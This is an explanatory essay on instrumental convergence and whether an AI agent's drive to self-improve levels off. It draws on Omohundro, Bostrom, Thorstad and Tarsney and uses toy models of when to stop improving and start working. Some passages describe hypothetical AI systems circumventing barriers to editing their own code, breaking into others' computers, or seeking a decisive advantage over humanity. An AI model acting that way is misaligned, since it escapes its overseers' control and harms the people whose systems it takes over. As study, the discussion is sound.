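# Does the instrumental drive toward self-improvement level off or keep compounding?

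## What would it mean for a drive to self-improve to level off?

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same instrumental goals. An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a company, or an AI system that repeatedly observes its situation, acts and checks the result until it meets a stopping condition. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve another goal. Writers usually count self-preservation, acquiring resources and self-improvement among the convergent instrumental goals, because all three can help an agent whether its final goal is to cure a disease or count grains of sand.

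Self-improvement is any use of an agent's resources to raise its own capability, or that of a successor meant to serve its goals. It looks useful for almost any goal, but it is less clear whether it stays useful. An agent that has already improved a great deal may have as much reason as ever to keep improving, or it may do better to stop and use its resources directly on its goals.

### Sharpening the axe

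A woodcutter has ten trees to fell. Felling them is the final goal for the day, and a sharp axe is an instrumental one. With a blunt axe, each tree takes an hour. Ten minutes of sharpening cuts that to 40 minutes, a second ten to 35, a third to 33 and a fourth to 32 and a half. Economists call the extra benefit from one more unit of effort (or of capability) the marginal return. Here it falls with each session, as the four sessions save 200, 50, 20 and 5 minutes across the ten trees. Each session takes ten minutes, so the woodcutter should do the first three and skip the fourth. The number of worthwhile sessions depends on how much work there is, even with the same whetstone. With one tree to fell, only the first session would be worthwhile, while with a thousand, the fourth would save more than eight hours.

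The drive to self-improve is the strength of an agent's instrumental reason to improve itself, measured by the share of time or resources the agent would rationally spend on doing so. The woodcutter's drive is 100 per cent for half an hour and zero afterwards. A drive levels off, or saturates, when it falls towards zero like this. The term does not imply any feeling. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro, an early writer on the subject, used "AI drives" to mean "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, found the word "drive" unhelpful because it suggests a psychological pull. He pointed out that people have good instrumental reasons to file their tax returns, but nobody says they have a drive to do it.

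How much work is waiting depends on the agent's horizon, the stretch of future time over which its present choices affect its goal. Operators of AI agents already have to consider this. *Serve Now or Improve Later?* (Wei, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that keeps failing on the same kind of request. It can keep trying to handle each request as it arrives, or use some of the same chips to build and test a reusable tool. In the paper's model, the tool's value is the number of times future requests will use it before demand ends, multiplied by the gain per use, minus the resources used to build it. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the tool takes two hours to build and then saves half an hour of computing in every hour of service. It needs four hours of use to make up for the two hours spent building it, so building it is worthwhile only if the work starts more than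 six hours before the requests stop.

A discount rate is the yearly rate at which an agent values later results less than earlier ones, so the future loses value gradually rather than all at once, as it does at a horizon. At 5 per cent, a result ten years away counts for about 61 per cent of what it would count for today. At 50 per cent it counts for less than 2 per cent, and an agent that impatient has little reason to invest in anything slow. Bostrom lists a very high discount rate among the reasons why even a superintelligence (an agent far beyond human ability) with no rivals might not develop some technologies.

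### What an AI system can improve

An AI system can improve itself in several ways. It can run faster, on better chips or leaner code, or run more copies of itself in parallel. It can find better algorithms, which get more out of the same chips, or add to its knowledge by keeping notes, building tools and studying its past mistakes. It can also train a successor that pursues the same goal. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treats such steps as investments. More computing power, faster computers and better algorithms yield mental work, some of which can go into producing more of all three. He calls the yield "returns on cognitive reinvestment".

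Some of these routes have already produced large gains. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level, estimates that each year computing per dollar improves about 1.5 times, spending on hardware grows about 2.5 times and better algorithms add a gain of about 3 times. The product is a little over 11, which the report rounds down to a tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute". Ten years at that rate would multiply effective compute ten billion times, enough in principle to run more copies of each of today's AI systems than there are people. The researchers consider every factor quite uncertain. The figures also cover a whole industry, and human engineers and investors drove most of the growth. They are therefore some evidence of how improvable AI has been, but very little evidence of what share of its own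 resources an AI system would put into improving itself.

Systems that take part in their own improvement are nevertheless a busy field of research. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, sorted 1,250 papers by what the system improves. In 393 papers, it improves its behaviour in use, such as its outputs, tools and memory. Another 340 concern training on material that the model generates, 318 concern the evaluator (the test used to decide whether a change is an improvement), and 139 concern the automation of AI research. The rest deal with theory, limits and safety. The counts are rough, since keyword rules did most of the sorting. Nearly all the papers study improvement against a fixed outside standard, usually with people checking the results. The survey defines self-improvement as a system helping to produce a better version of itself or its outputs, where an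 evaluator fixes what "better" means. An agent that improves itself for instrumental reasons already has an evaluator in its final goal, so more capability is better only to the extent that it brings that goal nearer.

Recursive self-improvement is self-improvement in which each gain also makes the agent better at producing the next, as when a smith forges a better hammer and uses it to forge an even better one. Writers use the term differently. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) requires that the system keep its modifications and use the revised version in later rounds of improvement. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) is stricter and requires the gains to continue along a sequence of systems, each helping to produce the next. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) uses the term much more loosely, for cases where humans still do almost all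 the work and for cases where the gains quickly fizzle out.

### Level, growth rate and drive

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good argued that the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

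Good (1959) had already described putting a good enough machine to work on designing a better one, in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) went through the argument step by step and made explicit that the sequence of ever better machines follows if every machine "does what it is capable of". This condition could fail, because a machine might be able to build a better one but have no reason to.

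Debates about self-improvement tend to conflate three quantities. The level of capability is how much the agent can do at a given moment. The growth rate is how fast that level rises, say in per cent per year. The drive is the share of its resources that the agent puts into raising the level. Good's conclusion is about the level and doesn't mention the drive. The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the idea, describes it as a claim that the intelligence of artificial agents will rise at a rapidly accelerating rate, which is about growth and also leaves out the drive.

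Two made-up agents show how much the three can differ. Agent A has to map every star in the galaxy, and agent B has to translate one cookbook. Both start with a capability of 100.

| Year | A: level at year's end | A: growth | A: drive | B: level at year's end | B: growth | B: drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 50% | 80% | 200 | 100% | 80% |
| 2 | 180 | 20% | 80% | 200 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 198 | 10% | 80% | 200 | 0% | 0% |
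| 4 | 208 | 5% | 80% | 200 | 0% | 0% |

Agent A's capability growth falls from 50 per cent to 5 per cent, but its drive to improve stays the same, because on a task that size even 5 per cent more capability saves an enormous amount of work. Agent B doubles its capability in the first year and could double it again in the second, but a capability of 200 is plenty for translating a cookbook, so it stops improving itself and starts translating. By year four the agents have nearly the same capability, and a chart of capability alone would show two flattened curves, even though only B's drive has levelled off.

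Growth can also happen without any drive. Yudkowsky's example is the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks in Chicago in 1942, in which neutron activity doubled every two minutes until the operators shut it down. Uranium bricks do not try to push out a rod that absorbs their neutrons, whereas a rational agent would look for a way around obstacles to its growth, at least as long as further growth was worth the effort.

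Much of the writing on levelling off concerns capability. Ord notes that exponential growth often turns out to be the start of an S-curve, which climbs steeply and then flattens as it nears some limit. Genewein and colleagues think frictions would normally make self-reinforcing growth flatten in the same way, though nobody knows at what point this would happen for AI. Chalmers gives a simple example of diminishing returns, in which a 10 per cent increase in intelligence leads to a 5 per cent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. If the halving continues for ever, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent.

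Chalmers distinguished diminishing returns from what he called "motivational defeaters", which include the chance that AI systems will be disinclined to build successors, perhaps because they see that successors are not in their interests. He thought motives, including human reluctance, were the most likely obstacle to capable systems building better ones, though he was not at all sure that anything would stop them. Measurements of research output bear on diminishing returns, but judging whether an agent will be disinclined to build a successor requires knowing what it is trying to do and how much of that is left.

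The drive is also the share of its resources that an agent uses for improvement, which is easy to confuse with the amount. Suppose an agent's computing power grows tenfold in a year, the rate Genewein and colleagues estimate for effective compute, and the agent cuts the share it uses for improvement from 50 per cent to 10. Its drive has fallen by four fifths, but it uses twice as much computing power for improvement as before, and its capability may be rising faster than ever.

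*From Grind to Grasp* points out that each further improvement can take more effort even while progress speeds up in calendar time, because more contributors work in parallel and shared methods keep them from repeating one another's work. A fast pace therefore doesn't prove that improvement has stayed easy.

### What more capability costs and what it is worth

An agent deciding whether to improve itself again has to weigh the benefit against what it would give up, much of which is other work it could have done. Wei and colleagues ran background computing on chips that were also answering users' requests. When the background work took half the capacity, an average of 38 to 84 per cent of requests failed or missed their deadlines, depending on the system. The background work was a synthetic stand-in for real improvement, but it competed for the chips in the same way.

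Whether self-improvement is worthwhile also depends on which resource is scarce. In another of their experiments, an agent built reusable tools that cut its use of tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes, to about a quarter of what it would have been without them. But the graphics chips were busy for nearly twice as long. An operator short of chip time would have been better off without the tools, unless they also improved the answers enough to compensate. Other drawbacks are harder to measure, including the risk that the improved system no longer pursues the same goal.

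The value of a self-improvement step depends on how much of the task remains, how much extra capability helps with it, how heavily the agent discounts future results, and whether rivals are improving too. Omohundro and Bostrom argued that self-improvement has some value for agents with almost any goal, though Bostrom added that an agent may still prefer less intelligence if gaining more has drawbacks. The drive lasts only if each new step is worth more than the work the agent would otherwise have done.

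As an agent improves, both what it gains from further improvement and what it gives up to get it change. An hour spent on self-improvement takes away more finished work when the agent is more capable, but each percentage point of improvement also adds more. The agent may get better at improving itself, but the easy improvements run out, so the next step could take more or less effort. The agent also gets through its task sooner, so unless the task is open-ended, less work remains for further improvement to help with.

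## Did the original argument say that self-improvement is always useful?

Most arguments that AI systems would want to improve themselves go back to Omohundro and Bostrom, but later writers often give a simpler version. In the standard account, as Salib (2026) summarizes it in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, an AI able to improve itself would do so, because better capabilities help with essentially any goal. Omohundro and Bostrom both qualified the claim. Omohundro expected almost every powerful system to try to improve itself, but thought some changes would be disastrous by the system's own standards. Bostrom described several kinds of agent that would rather not become more intelligent.

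### Changes that last

Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) begins its account of AI drives with self-improvement. He presented the paper at a conference in March 2008, and the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), gives the shortest version of the argument.

Omohundro's argument starts with a system that takes whatever actions are most likely to achieve its goal. The argument doesn't depend on the goal or the system's design. His example is a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. Once the robot is powerful enough, it can change its own software or hardware. A more efficient way of searching for moves would help in every later game, while moving a bishop affects only the current one. Omohundro says a change like this brings "better performance forever". The robot therefore has a strong reason to look for such changes, even though nobody gave it that goal.

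The argument depends on how long the benefits last, and is strongest if they last forever. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, added that a gain in efficiency takes a one-time effort and benefits the system for the rest of its lifetime, so it is worth more the sooner the system makes it. Suppose the chess robot stops playing for a month to rewrite its search, and then wins 1 per cent more games. If it goes on playing for 100 years, it gains a year's worth of wins for a month's work. If it has only five years left, it gains about 18 days' worth and would have done better to keep playing. A change also helps only until a better one replaces it. If the robot would have found a faster search a year later anyway, without building on the first, it gains less than four days' worth of wins from the month's work.

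Permanence also makes mistakes more serious. A modification that subtly changed the system's goal would make it act badly, as judged by its present goal, for the rest of its existence. Omohundro imagined a book-loving agent that acquires the goal of burning books through a mutation or an arsonist's suggestion. He expected systems to deliberate carefully, study their own workings in detail and spell out their goals before changing themselves. This preparation adds to the resources each improvement requires.

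Omohundro nevertheless thought it hopeless to try to stop such systems from improving themselves. He thought a system without access to its own code would look for a way around the barrier, and a system designed to feel revulsion at changing its code might build a second agent to do the forbidden computing. The second example works only if the revulsion is narrow, so that the system dislikes editing its code but would welcome the result. If its final goal rules out becoming more capable by any route, it has no reason to build the second agent, because doing so would also defeat that goal. An agent could have an aversion that broad, though designers may find it very hard to specify.

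### How much rationality an agent needs

Omohundro (2011) also described a point at which one kind of self-improvement ends. He wrote in a set of slides that every limited AI will want to improve itself but that "Fully rational systems have no need". A fully rational system can't improve its choices because it always takes the action with the highest expected utility. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how much the agent values it, and expected utility is the average of those numbers, weighted by how likely each outcome is.

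Real systems will rarely become fully rational. By the formula in the slides, an agent that makes N choices, with S possible sensations and A possible actions each time, needs roughly N × S<sup>N</sup> × A<sup>N</sup> steps of computing to do so. That is 10<sup>21</sup> steps with ten of each, and about 2 × 10<sup>41</sup> with twenty choices instead of ten. Omohundro therefore conjectured that self-improving systems approach the best mind that their computing resources allow. A system close to that limit gains little from rewriting its software, but it can still acquire more hardware, which makes a better mind possible. His chess robot also seeks computing power, and money for chess books and tutors. The end point he described therefore applies only to making better use of fixed resources, which is one form of self-improvement.

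Some tasks need hardly any intelligence. In another example from the slides, an agent is on a line with food at the left end and electric shocks at the right. Its best strategy is always to move left, which takes no senses, memory or thought, so a cleverer agent would do no better. In a complex environment, extra computing keeps helping for much longer. In both cases, the agent should stop adding computing when the resources used by the next unit outweigh what it contributes.

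Omohundro's "resource balance principle" generalises this. A rational system moves resources to whichever part would add most to expected utility, until a little more would add the same amount anywhere. Omohundro applied the principle to things like memory, sense organs and the effort spent on mathematical theorems, but it also applies to the choice between improving and working. An agent should spend an hour on improvement only if that would add more to its final goal than an hour of work. The share of time spent on improvement could be 90 per cent or zero, depending on the agent and its task.

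### Agents that prefer less intelligence

Bostrom put cognitive enhancement (gains in rationality and intelligence) on his list of convergent instrumental goals because better reasoning tends to improve an agent's decisions, and better decisions make the agent more likely to achieve its goals. Most of his discussion deals with exceptions to this.

Some improvements in reasoning are useless to the agent. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of rain tomorrow and a 60 per cent chance that it will stay dry. A bookmaker can sell them two tickets at 60p each, one paying £1 if it rins and the other paying £1 if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the buyer is certain to lose 20p. Philosophers use such cases to argue that beliefs should obey the rules of probability. Bostrom pointed out that an agent that never meets such a bookmaker, or never bets, loses little by leaving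 its beliefs inconsistent and saves some effort. Omohundro had expected a self-improving AI to remove even irrationalities that nobody was exploiting yet, but only if this didn't take too many resources. They differ mainly on how often the repair would be worth the resources it takes.

An agent may also have little use for intelligence of its own if it can get reliable expert advice. Somebody still has to make the adviser competent, so the agent may have more reason to improve the adviser than itself. Other agents have final goals that involve not knowing certain facts, or find that knowing less helps them make credible commitments or satisfy other people's wishes.

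Intelligence can also take more resources than it is worth, since acquiring it takes time and effort, and keeping it takes storage and processing. Bostrom's example is the larva of the sea squirt, a small marine animal. The larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. Its brain was useful for finding the rock, but afterwards it only uses up energy. The larva therefore goes further than an agent whose drive to self-improvement has fallen to zero, because it is better off with less brain than it had.

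Bostrom expected a rational agent to value cognitive enhancement very highly "at least" in one special case, where its final goals are fairly unbounded, so there is always more to achieve, and it is in a position to become the first superintelligence. It might then gain a decisive advantage and be able to shape the future of life from Earth, and of any resources within reach in space, as it liked. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible could meet both conditions. An agent that wants 32 paperclips doesn't meet the first, and no new agent can meet the second if other superintelligences already exist.

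Even a superintelligence with no rivals might leave some technologies undeveloped. Apart from impatience, Bostrom listed these reasons:

- It foresees no use for the technology, or expects it to cost more than it is worth.
- One of its final values forbids that line of development.
- It is unsure of its own stability. A world government might avoid technology that would help rebels, or weapons that would make its own collapse more destructive.
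- It has made a binding commitment not to develop the technology, and the commitment still holds even though breaking it would now be convenient.

His examples of useful technology include algorithms that let a software agent think faster on the same hardware, which is a form of self-improvement. But an agent unsure of its stability might decide against creating a more capable copy that could turn on it.

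### Small gains that never run out

Bostrom's discussion of resources shows why diminishing returns may not be enough to end the drive. The agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips can count them again after making them, in case it made a mistake. If it starts with a one in a thousand chance of error and each check removes nine tenths of the remaining chance, the tenth check reduces the chance by less than one in a trillion. That is still a reduction, so if the agent has no better use for its resources, it will go on checking and acquiring equipment to check with. It will keep spending all its resources this way, but even a very slight wish to save electricity would be enough to stop it.

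The drive fades only if the benefit of the next step falls below its cost, and costs can fall along with benefits. Once a civilisation can build self-copying spacecraft, launching one could gradually bring in the resources of much of the observable universe. Bostrom argued that even an agent that cared only about its home planet could put those resources into computers that work out better ways of using the planet, and into ever stronger defences to protect it. He thought this might continue indefinitely despite "steeply declining returns", because the cost of more resources would keep declining too.

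A constant discount rate also doesn't make the drive fade over time. Today, the agent discounts the cost of a launch 100 million years away as heavily as its benefit, so the benefit is as large relative to the cost as it would be for a launch next year. An impatient agent may invest little from the start, but impatience gives it no reason to invest less later.

### From useful to pursued

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, pointed out that Bostrom's thesis moves from one claim to another. The first, which Thorstad calls Goal Realization, is that certain things would help with a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations. The second, Goal Pursuit, is that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things. Arguments that AI endangers humanity need the much stronger claim that agents would probably pursue such things so far that success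 would permanently disempower humanity, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most people want some money or influence, but very few would seriously harm others to get a lot of either, and hardly anyone tries to control the world. Thorstad thinks the leading arguments fail to show that AI agents would be different.

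He was writing about power, and his point about scruples applies only in part to self-improvement. Studying better algorithms doesn't have to hurt anyone, so an agent that cares about fairness can still do it. Scruples would matter if the agent needed other people's computers, which Omohundro's chess robot breaks into. The distinction between what is useful to an agent and what it pursues carries over completely, since an agent with several goals may find self-improvement useful for all of them and still have something better to do. The question of degree carries over too, because even if nearly every agent would put some effort into self-improvement, we wouldn't know how much.

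Some researchers have tried to close these gaps with mathematics. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that positions with more options tend to be better for most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes. They counted these ways by reshuffling the rewards among the outcomes. Thorstad objects that agents act on the values they have, not on reshuffled ones. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to his options means that far more reshuffles of his values favour a crime, but it doesn't make him more likely to commit one. The objection is strongest when training gives an agent fairly good values, as Thorstad expects it to. If designers can neither choose an agent's goals reliably nor check them, counting possible goals is easier to defend.

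### When nobody knows the goal

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, worked out what we can predict about an agent if we know nothing about its goals. The agent maximises expected utility, and its utility function is drawn at random. The draw treats all outcomes alike and excludes no utility function in advance, except that the agent almost certainly isn't indifferent between all outcomes. Tarsney calls any set of probabilities for the possible outcomes a lottery. The more lotteries an agent can bring about, the more power it has.

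Suppose position X offers every lottery that position Y does, and some others. Tarsney proved that a random agent is more likely to choose X than Y. It may still choose Y if it has no use for the extra lotteries. If X extends the range in every direction, so that the agent can do better whatever it wants, the agent chooses X with probability 1. The results are weaker when he compares only how wide the two ranges are, regardless of which outcomes they favour.

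Even the strongest result implies very little about how much an agent gains by improving itself. Suppose there are three possible outcomes, A, B and C, and an agent can now give its favourite a 60 per cent chance and each of the others 20 per cent. By improving itself, it could give its favourite 80 per cent and each of the others 10 per cent. Every agent that isn't indifferent between the three would gain from this. The table compares two agents that both like A best but differ in how much they mind getting B or C. The last column assumes that the attempt might fail completely, leaving both agents with a result worth zero to them.

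| Agent | Value of A, B and C | Expected utility now | After improving | Gain | Highest risk of failure worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to please | 1, 0, 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 25% |
| Easy to please | 1, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.2% |

The same improvement is worth a hundred times as much to the agent that is harder to satisfy. If making the improvement used up 0.01 units of utility, only that agent would go ahead.

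Tarsney treats self-improvement as a way of getting information, since a better mind can learn more from the evidence it already has. An agent can always ignore what it learns, so information it gets without giving anything up never leaves it with fewer options. This is close to a theorem of I. J. Good. But agents almost always have to give something up to get information, as Tarsney acknowledges, and most choices close off some options while opening others. Self-improvement is usually such a choice, because resources used for it are no longer available for the work itself.

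Tarsney found that when each option offers something the other lacks, power often doesn't determine which one a random agent would choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. An agent can either rule one out, leaving the other nine equally likely, or raise the chance of one to a quarter, leaving each of the others at one in twelve. An agent that likes all but one outcome should rule that one out, while an agent that likes only one should raise the chance of that one. Nobody can say which choice is more likely without knowing more about how agents get their goals.

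Tarsney thinks the convergence claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most agents would find this tempting unless their prospects were already very good or the attempt meant giving up a lot. The claim should also be more predictive about self-improvement when it is a route to that much power, which is close to Bostrom's special case. Tarsney thinks the claim may have relatively little predictive value in a world of many strong agents, where seeking power is risky and rules out things like a quiet private life. In his model, absolute power already has the highest possible expected utility, so an agent that had it would gain nothing from further improvement, though he doubts any real agent could get quite that far.

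An agent might also intrinsically dislike seeking power, and could likewise dislike changing itself. Tarsney accepts that nobody could then be certain what an agent will choose. But as long as its goals are unknown, he sees no reason to think it more likely to dislike power than to like it, so a general tendency towards power could remain.

Apart from the result with probability 1, Tarsney doesn't say how much more likely an agent is to choose the more powerful option. Omohundro and Bostrom gave no figures for the strength of the drive either. Their arguments establish that an agent with almost any goal has more reason to choose the option that makes it more capable, if both options require the same resources and leave its goal unchanged, but not how much of its resources it should devote to becoming more capable.

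## When should an agent stop improving itself and get to work?

An agent that knows how fast it can improve and how much work is waiting can calculate how long to spend on improvement. In the simplest model, it improves for s years, reaches capability A(s), and then works at that level. Doubling its capability doubles the work it does in a year. Real agents can alternate between improving and working or do both at once, and nobody knows their growth curves, so the cases and figures here are only illustrations.

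### Working to a deadline

Suppose the agent has T years until a deadline and wants to get as much done by then as it can. After improving for s years it has T − s left, so it gets A(s) × (T − s) done. Another day of improvement takes away a day of work but makes every remaining day slightly more productive. If capability is growing by 0.1 per cent a day and 2,000 days remain, another day of improvement adds about two days' worth of work, and the agent should keep improving. With 500 days left, it adds only half a day's worth, so the agent should already be working. The time to stop is when the gain equals the loss:

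A′/A = 1/(T − s)

A′ is the speed at which capability is rising, so A′/A is its growth rate. An agent with 20 years left should stop improving itself once its capability's growth rate falls to 5 per cent a year.

How soon that happens depends on how quickly further improvements get harder to find. If capability grows at a constant rate g, the agent should stop improving itself and start work at time s = T − 1/g, where T is the deadline. At 50 per cent a year, compounding continuously, it should keep only the last two years for work, whether the deadline is ten years away or a hundred. With ten years and a starting capability of 1, it gets 109 units of work done in those two years, compared with 10 if it had worked from the start. If the deadline is less than two years away, it should start work immediately.

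Growth may instead slow as the easy gains run out. One model of this is a power law, A = A<sub>0</sub>(1 + s/τ)<sup>p</sup>, where A<sub>0</sub> is the starting capability, τ determines how soon growth slows, and a higher p means faster growth throughout. The agent should then stop at s = (pT − τ)/(1 + p), or not improve at all if pT is no more than τ. The table uses p = 0.5 and τ = 1 year, so growth starts at 50 per cent a year and halves after one year. In the last column, capability starts at 1 and can never exceed 10, and each year of improvement closes half the remaining gap to 10.

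| Time until deadline | Years of improvement: constant growth | Years of improvement: power law | Years of improvement: ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 10 years | 8 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| 100 years | 98 | 32.7 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 years | 998 | 332.7 | 9.3 |

With a ceiling, s grows like the logarithm of T, so making the horizon ten times longer adds little more than three years of improvement. The share of time spent on improvement drops from 25 per cent with a ten-year horizon to less than 1 per cent with a thousand-year one. Under the power law, the share approaches a third as the horizon lengthens. An agent with 100 years should keep improving until its growth has fallen from 50 to 1.5 per cent a year, because even slow growth is worth having with 67 years of work ahead.

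If an agent's progress stalls and then picks up again, following the rule may lead it to stop improving itself during the lull, even though a breakthrough a year later would more than make up for the wait. An agent that expects a breakthrough has to compare the total work it would do if it stopped improving now with the total if it kept going.

*The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) applied the same rule to developers of large AI models. A developer with a deadline can start training now or wait for better chips. Waiting corresponds to improvement, although the chip makers do the improving, and training corresponds to work. The researchers estimated that the computing power a dollar buys grows by about 28 per cent a year, which makes the best length for a training run 1/0.28, or about 3.6 years. When they also allowed for better algorithms, the best length fell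 to 1.2 years. Epoch AI, the research organisation that published the analysis, later revised the growth rates upwards and got 8.6 months.

Developers don't seem to make this calculation. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* covers 95 past training runs. The average run used a chip that was two and a half years out of date, and the longest took six months, within all but the strictest limits the model implied. AI researchers said that progress in hardware and software was too hard to predict to plan around. The rule gives the best choice for an agent that knows its growth curve, but an AI system may be no better at forecasting its own progress than these developers were at forecasting chips.

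Sevilla and colleagues also pointed out that a developer who rents chips should wait much longer and then train very briefly on a great many of them. An AI agent that could run thousands of copies of itself just before a deadline would have the same reason to put off its work.

### A job that ends

Many tasks have a fixed size instead of a deadline, and the agent wants to finish as soon as possible. If the job takes W units of work and the agent first spends s years improving itself, it finishes after s + W/A(s) years. Another day of improvement is worthwhile if it shortens the remaining work by more than a day. As before, the agent should stop when its growth rate equals one divided by the years of work ahead, but now those years shrink as capability rises. If capability grows at a constant rate g, the agent should stop when A = gW.

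If an agent starts with a capability of 1, grows by 50 per cent a year and has a job of 100 units, it should improve for 7.8 years, until its capability reaches 50, and then finish the job in two years. Without improvement, the job would take 100 years. A job ten times larger needs another 4.6 years of improvement but still only two years of work. So an agent with a limited goal can spend most of its time on self-improvement, here about 80 per cent, but the self-improvement ends on a definite date.

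*The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, a 1999 paper by Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, works out when scientists should buy a computer and start a calculation, and when they should wait for a faster machine. If computing power at a given price doubles about every 18 months, as Moore's law predicts, a calculation that would take less than 26 months on today's machine will finish earliest if it starts today. For anything longer, the scientists should wait until a new machine could do it in 26 months. For example, a 41-month calculation would finish about three months sooner if they waited a year to start. *Computational Asteroseismology* reports that some astronomers checked their own project and found that its calculations fell below the threshold, so they had been right to build their computer without waiting.

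Spacecraft designers face a similar choice, because a faster probe launched later may overtake one already on its way. *Energy, incessant obsolescence, and the first interstellar missions* (2011) calls this the "incessant obsolescence postulate" and adds that it will eventually stop holding. Andrew Kennedy showed in 2006 that if speeds grow exponentially, there is a best date to launch. The speed of light also limits how much probes can improve, as *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* (2017) emphasises. A probe travelling at a fifth of light speed reaches a star four light years away in 20 years, and no probe can get there in less than four. Once such a probe is ready, waiting more than 16 years for a better one can't lead to an earlier arrival.

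### Putting it off for ever

Suppose the agent has no deadline and an endless supply of work, but discounts later results at a yearly rate ρ. Another year of improvement raises its later output by its growth rate, A′/A, and lowers the present value of that output by ρ, so it should stop improving when A′/A = ρ. With the same power law as before, an agent that discounts at 5 per cent improves for nine years, and one that discounts at 1 per cent improves for 49. Because ρ is constant, the agent stops only if its growth rate falls to ρ.

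If growth stays above ρ for ever, the agent always does better to wait another year, but an agent that always waits never starts and achieves nothing. In 1983 the philosopher John Pollock posed this puzzle by asking when to drink a bottle of EverBetter Wine, which goes on improving for ever. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reprints the puzzle. The same difficulty arises in AI theory, where it has prompted the remark that "immortal agents are lazy". In an example from *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, an agent can claim a single reward whenever it likes, and the reward is worth 1/2 in the second round, 2/3 in the third and 99/100 in the hundredth. An agent that maximises its reward over unlimited time never claims it, because waiting always brings a larger one.

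*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) describes a man in Purgatory whom God offers two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell. He accepts. The next evening, God offers to add two more days in Heaven if he first spends another day in Hell, and he accepts again. He keeps accepting and spends eternity in Hell. His mistake is to judge each offer by itself without asking which later offers he will accept. A self-improving agent makes the same mistake if it compares starting work now with starting next year without asking whether it would really start next year.

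If the agent can commit itself to a starting date, it has no best date to choose, because a later one is always better. Arntzenius and colleagues think that in such cases we can only rank the options, and any date is better than never. An agent that can't commit itself is a harder case, because when the date arrives, it has the same reason to wait as before. If it expects to wait forever, it should start now, but if it expects to start next year, it should wait until then. Arntzenius and colleagues argue that an agent can choose rationally every time and still get a disastrous result, and that the fault lies in its inability to commit itself. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, rejects this defence, which has surprising implications for other disputes about rational choice. *Rational powers in action III instrumental rationality and indeterminate ends* argues instead that someone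 can be irrational over a whole afternoon without being irrational at any moment in it. For example, a person who means to bake a cake can always put it off a little longer, until it is clearly too late. Arntzenius and colleagues object that a rule about whole sequences of choices can't motivate anybody, because people face only one decision at a time.

In *Against Optimality*, Pollock later argued that looking for the best plan is a mistake because a better plan almost always exists. An agent can usually improve on its chosen plan by adding a useful step to one it rejected. For example, a robot that has chosen one of two offices for a document delivery could always consider going to the other and also recharging its battery. An agent that had to rule out every better plan before acting could hardly ever act.

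Endless postponement of this sort requires growth that never slows down, which is probably physically impossible. Bostrom noted that because nothing travels faster than light, an agent spreading through space can gather resources only at a polynomial rate, meaning in proportion to some fixed power of time. If its capability grew in proportion to the volume it had reached, its annual growth rate would be three divided by the number of years since it set out. An agent discounting at 1 per cent a year would stop improving itself after 300 years, and one discounting at 0.01 per cent would stop after 30,000. This is compatible with Bostrom's argument that discounting wouldn't end the expansion, because he was thinking of self-copying spacecraft, which an agent can launch while it gets on with other work. Here, the agent gives up a whole year of work for each further year of improvement, and that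 loss grows along with its capability.

An agent with a finite horizon can also put off its work for ever if that horizon keeps moving. Suppose an agent grows by 50 per cent a year and always plans for the next ten years. It plans to improve for eight years and then work for two. But each year it makes a new ten-year plan that again begins with eight years of improvement, so it never starts work. *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) gives a similar example, in which an agent looks only two steps ahead and always delays the move that would bring a reward. If growth slows, such an agent does eventually start work, but it still waits too long. Under the power law it starts after four years, whereas an agent with a fixed ten-year deadline starts after 2.7.

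People often put things off because they give too much weight to the present, so a big effort always looks easier next week. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) describes a simulated agent that procrastinated when its programmers gave it hyperbolic discounting, under which an extra day's delay matters much more now than a year from now. Preparation can also be procrastination. In an example from *Present-Biased Optimization* (2020), someone who should read one thick book on a subject starts with a digest of one part of it, then reads another digest, and never gets to the book. A rational agent wouldn't do this, so although it looks much like self-improvement, it isn't evidence of a strong drive.

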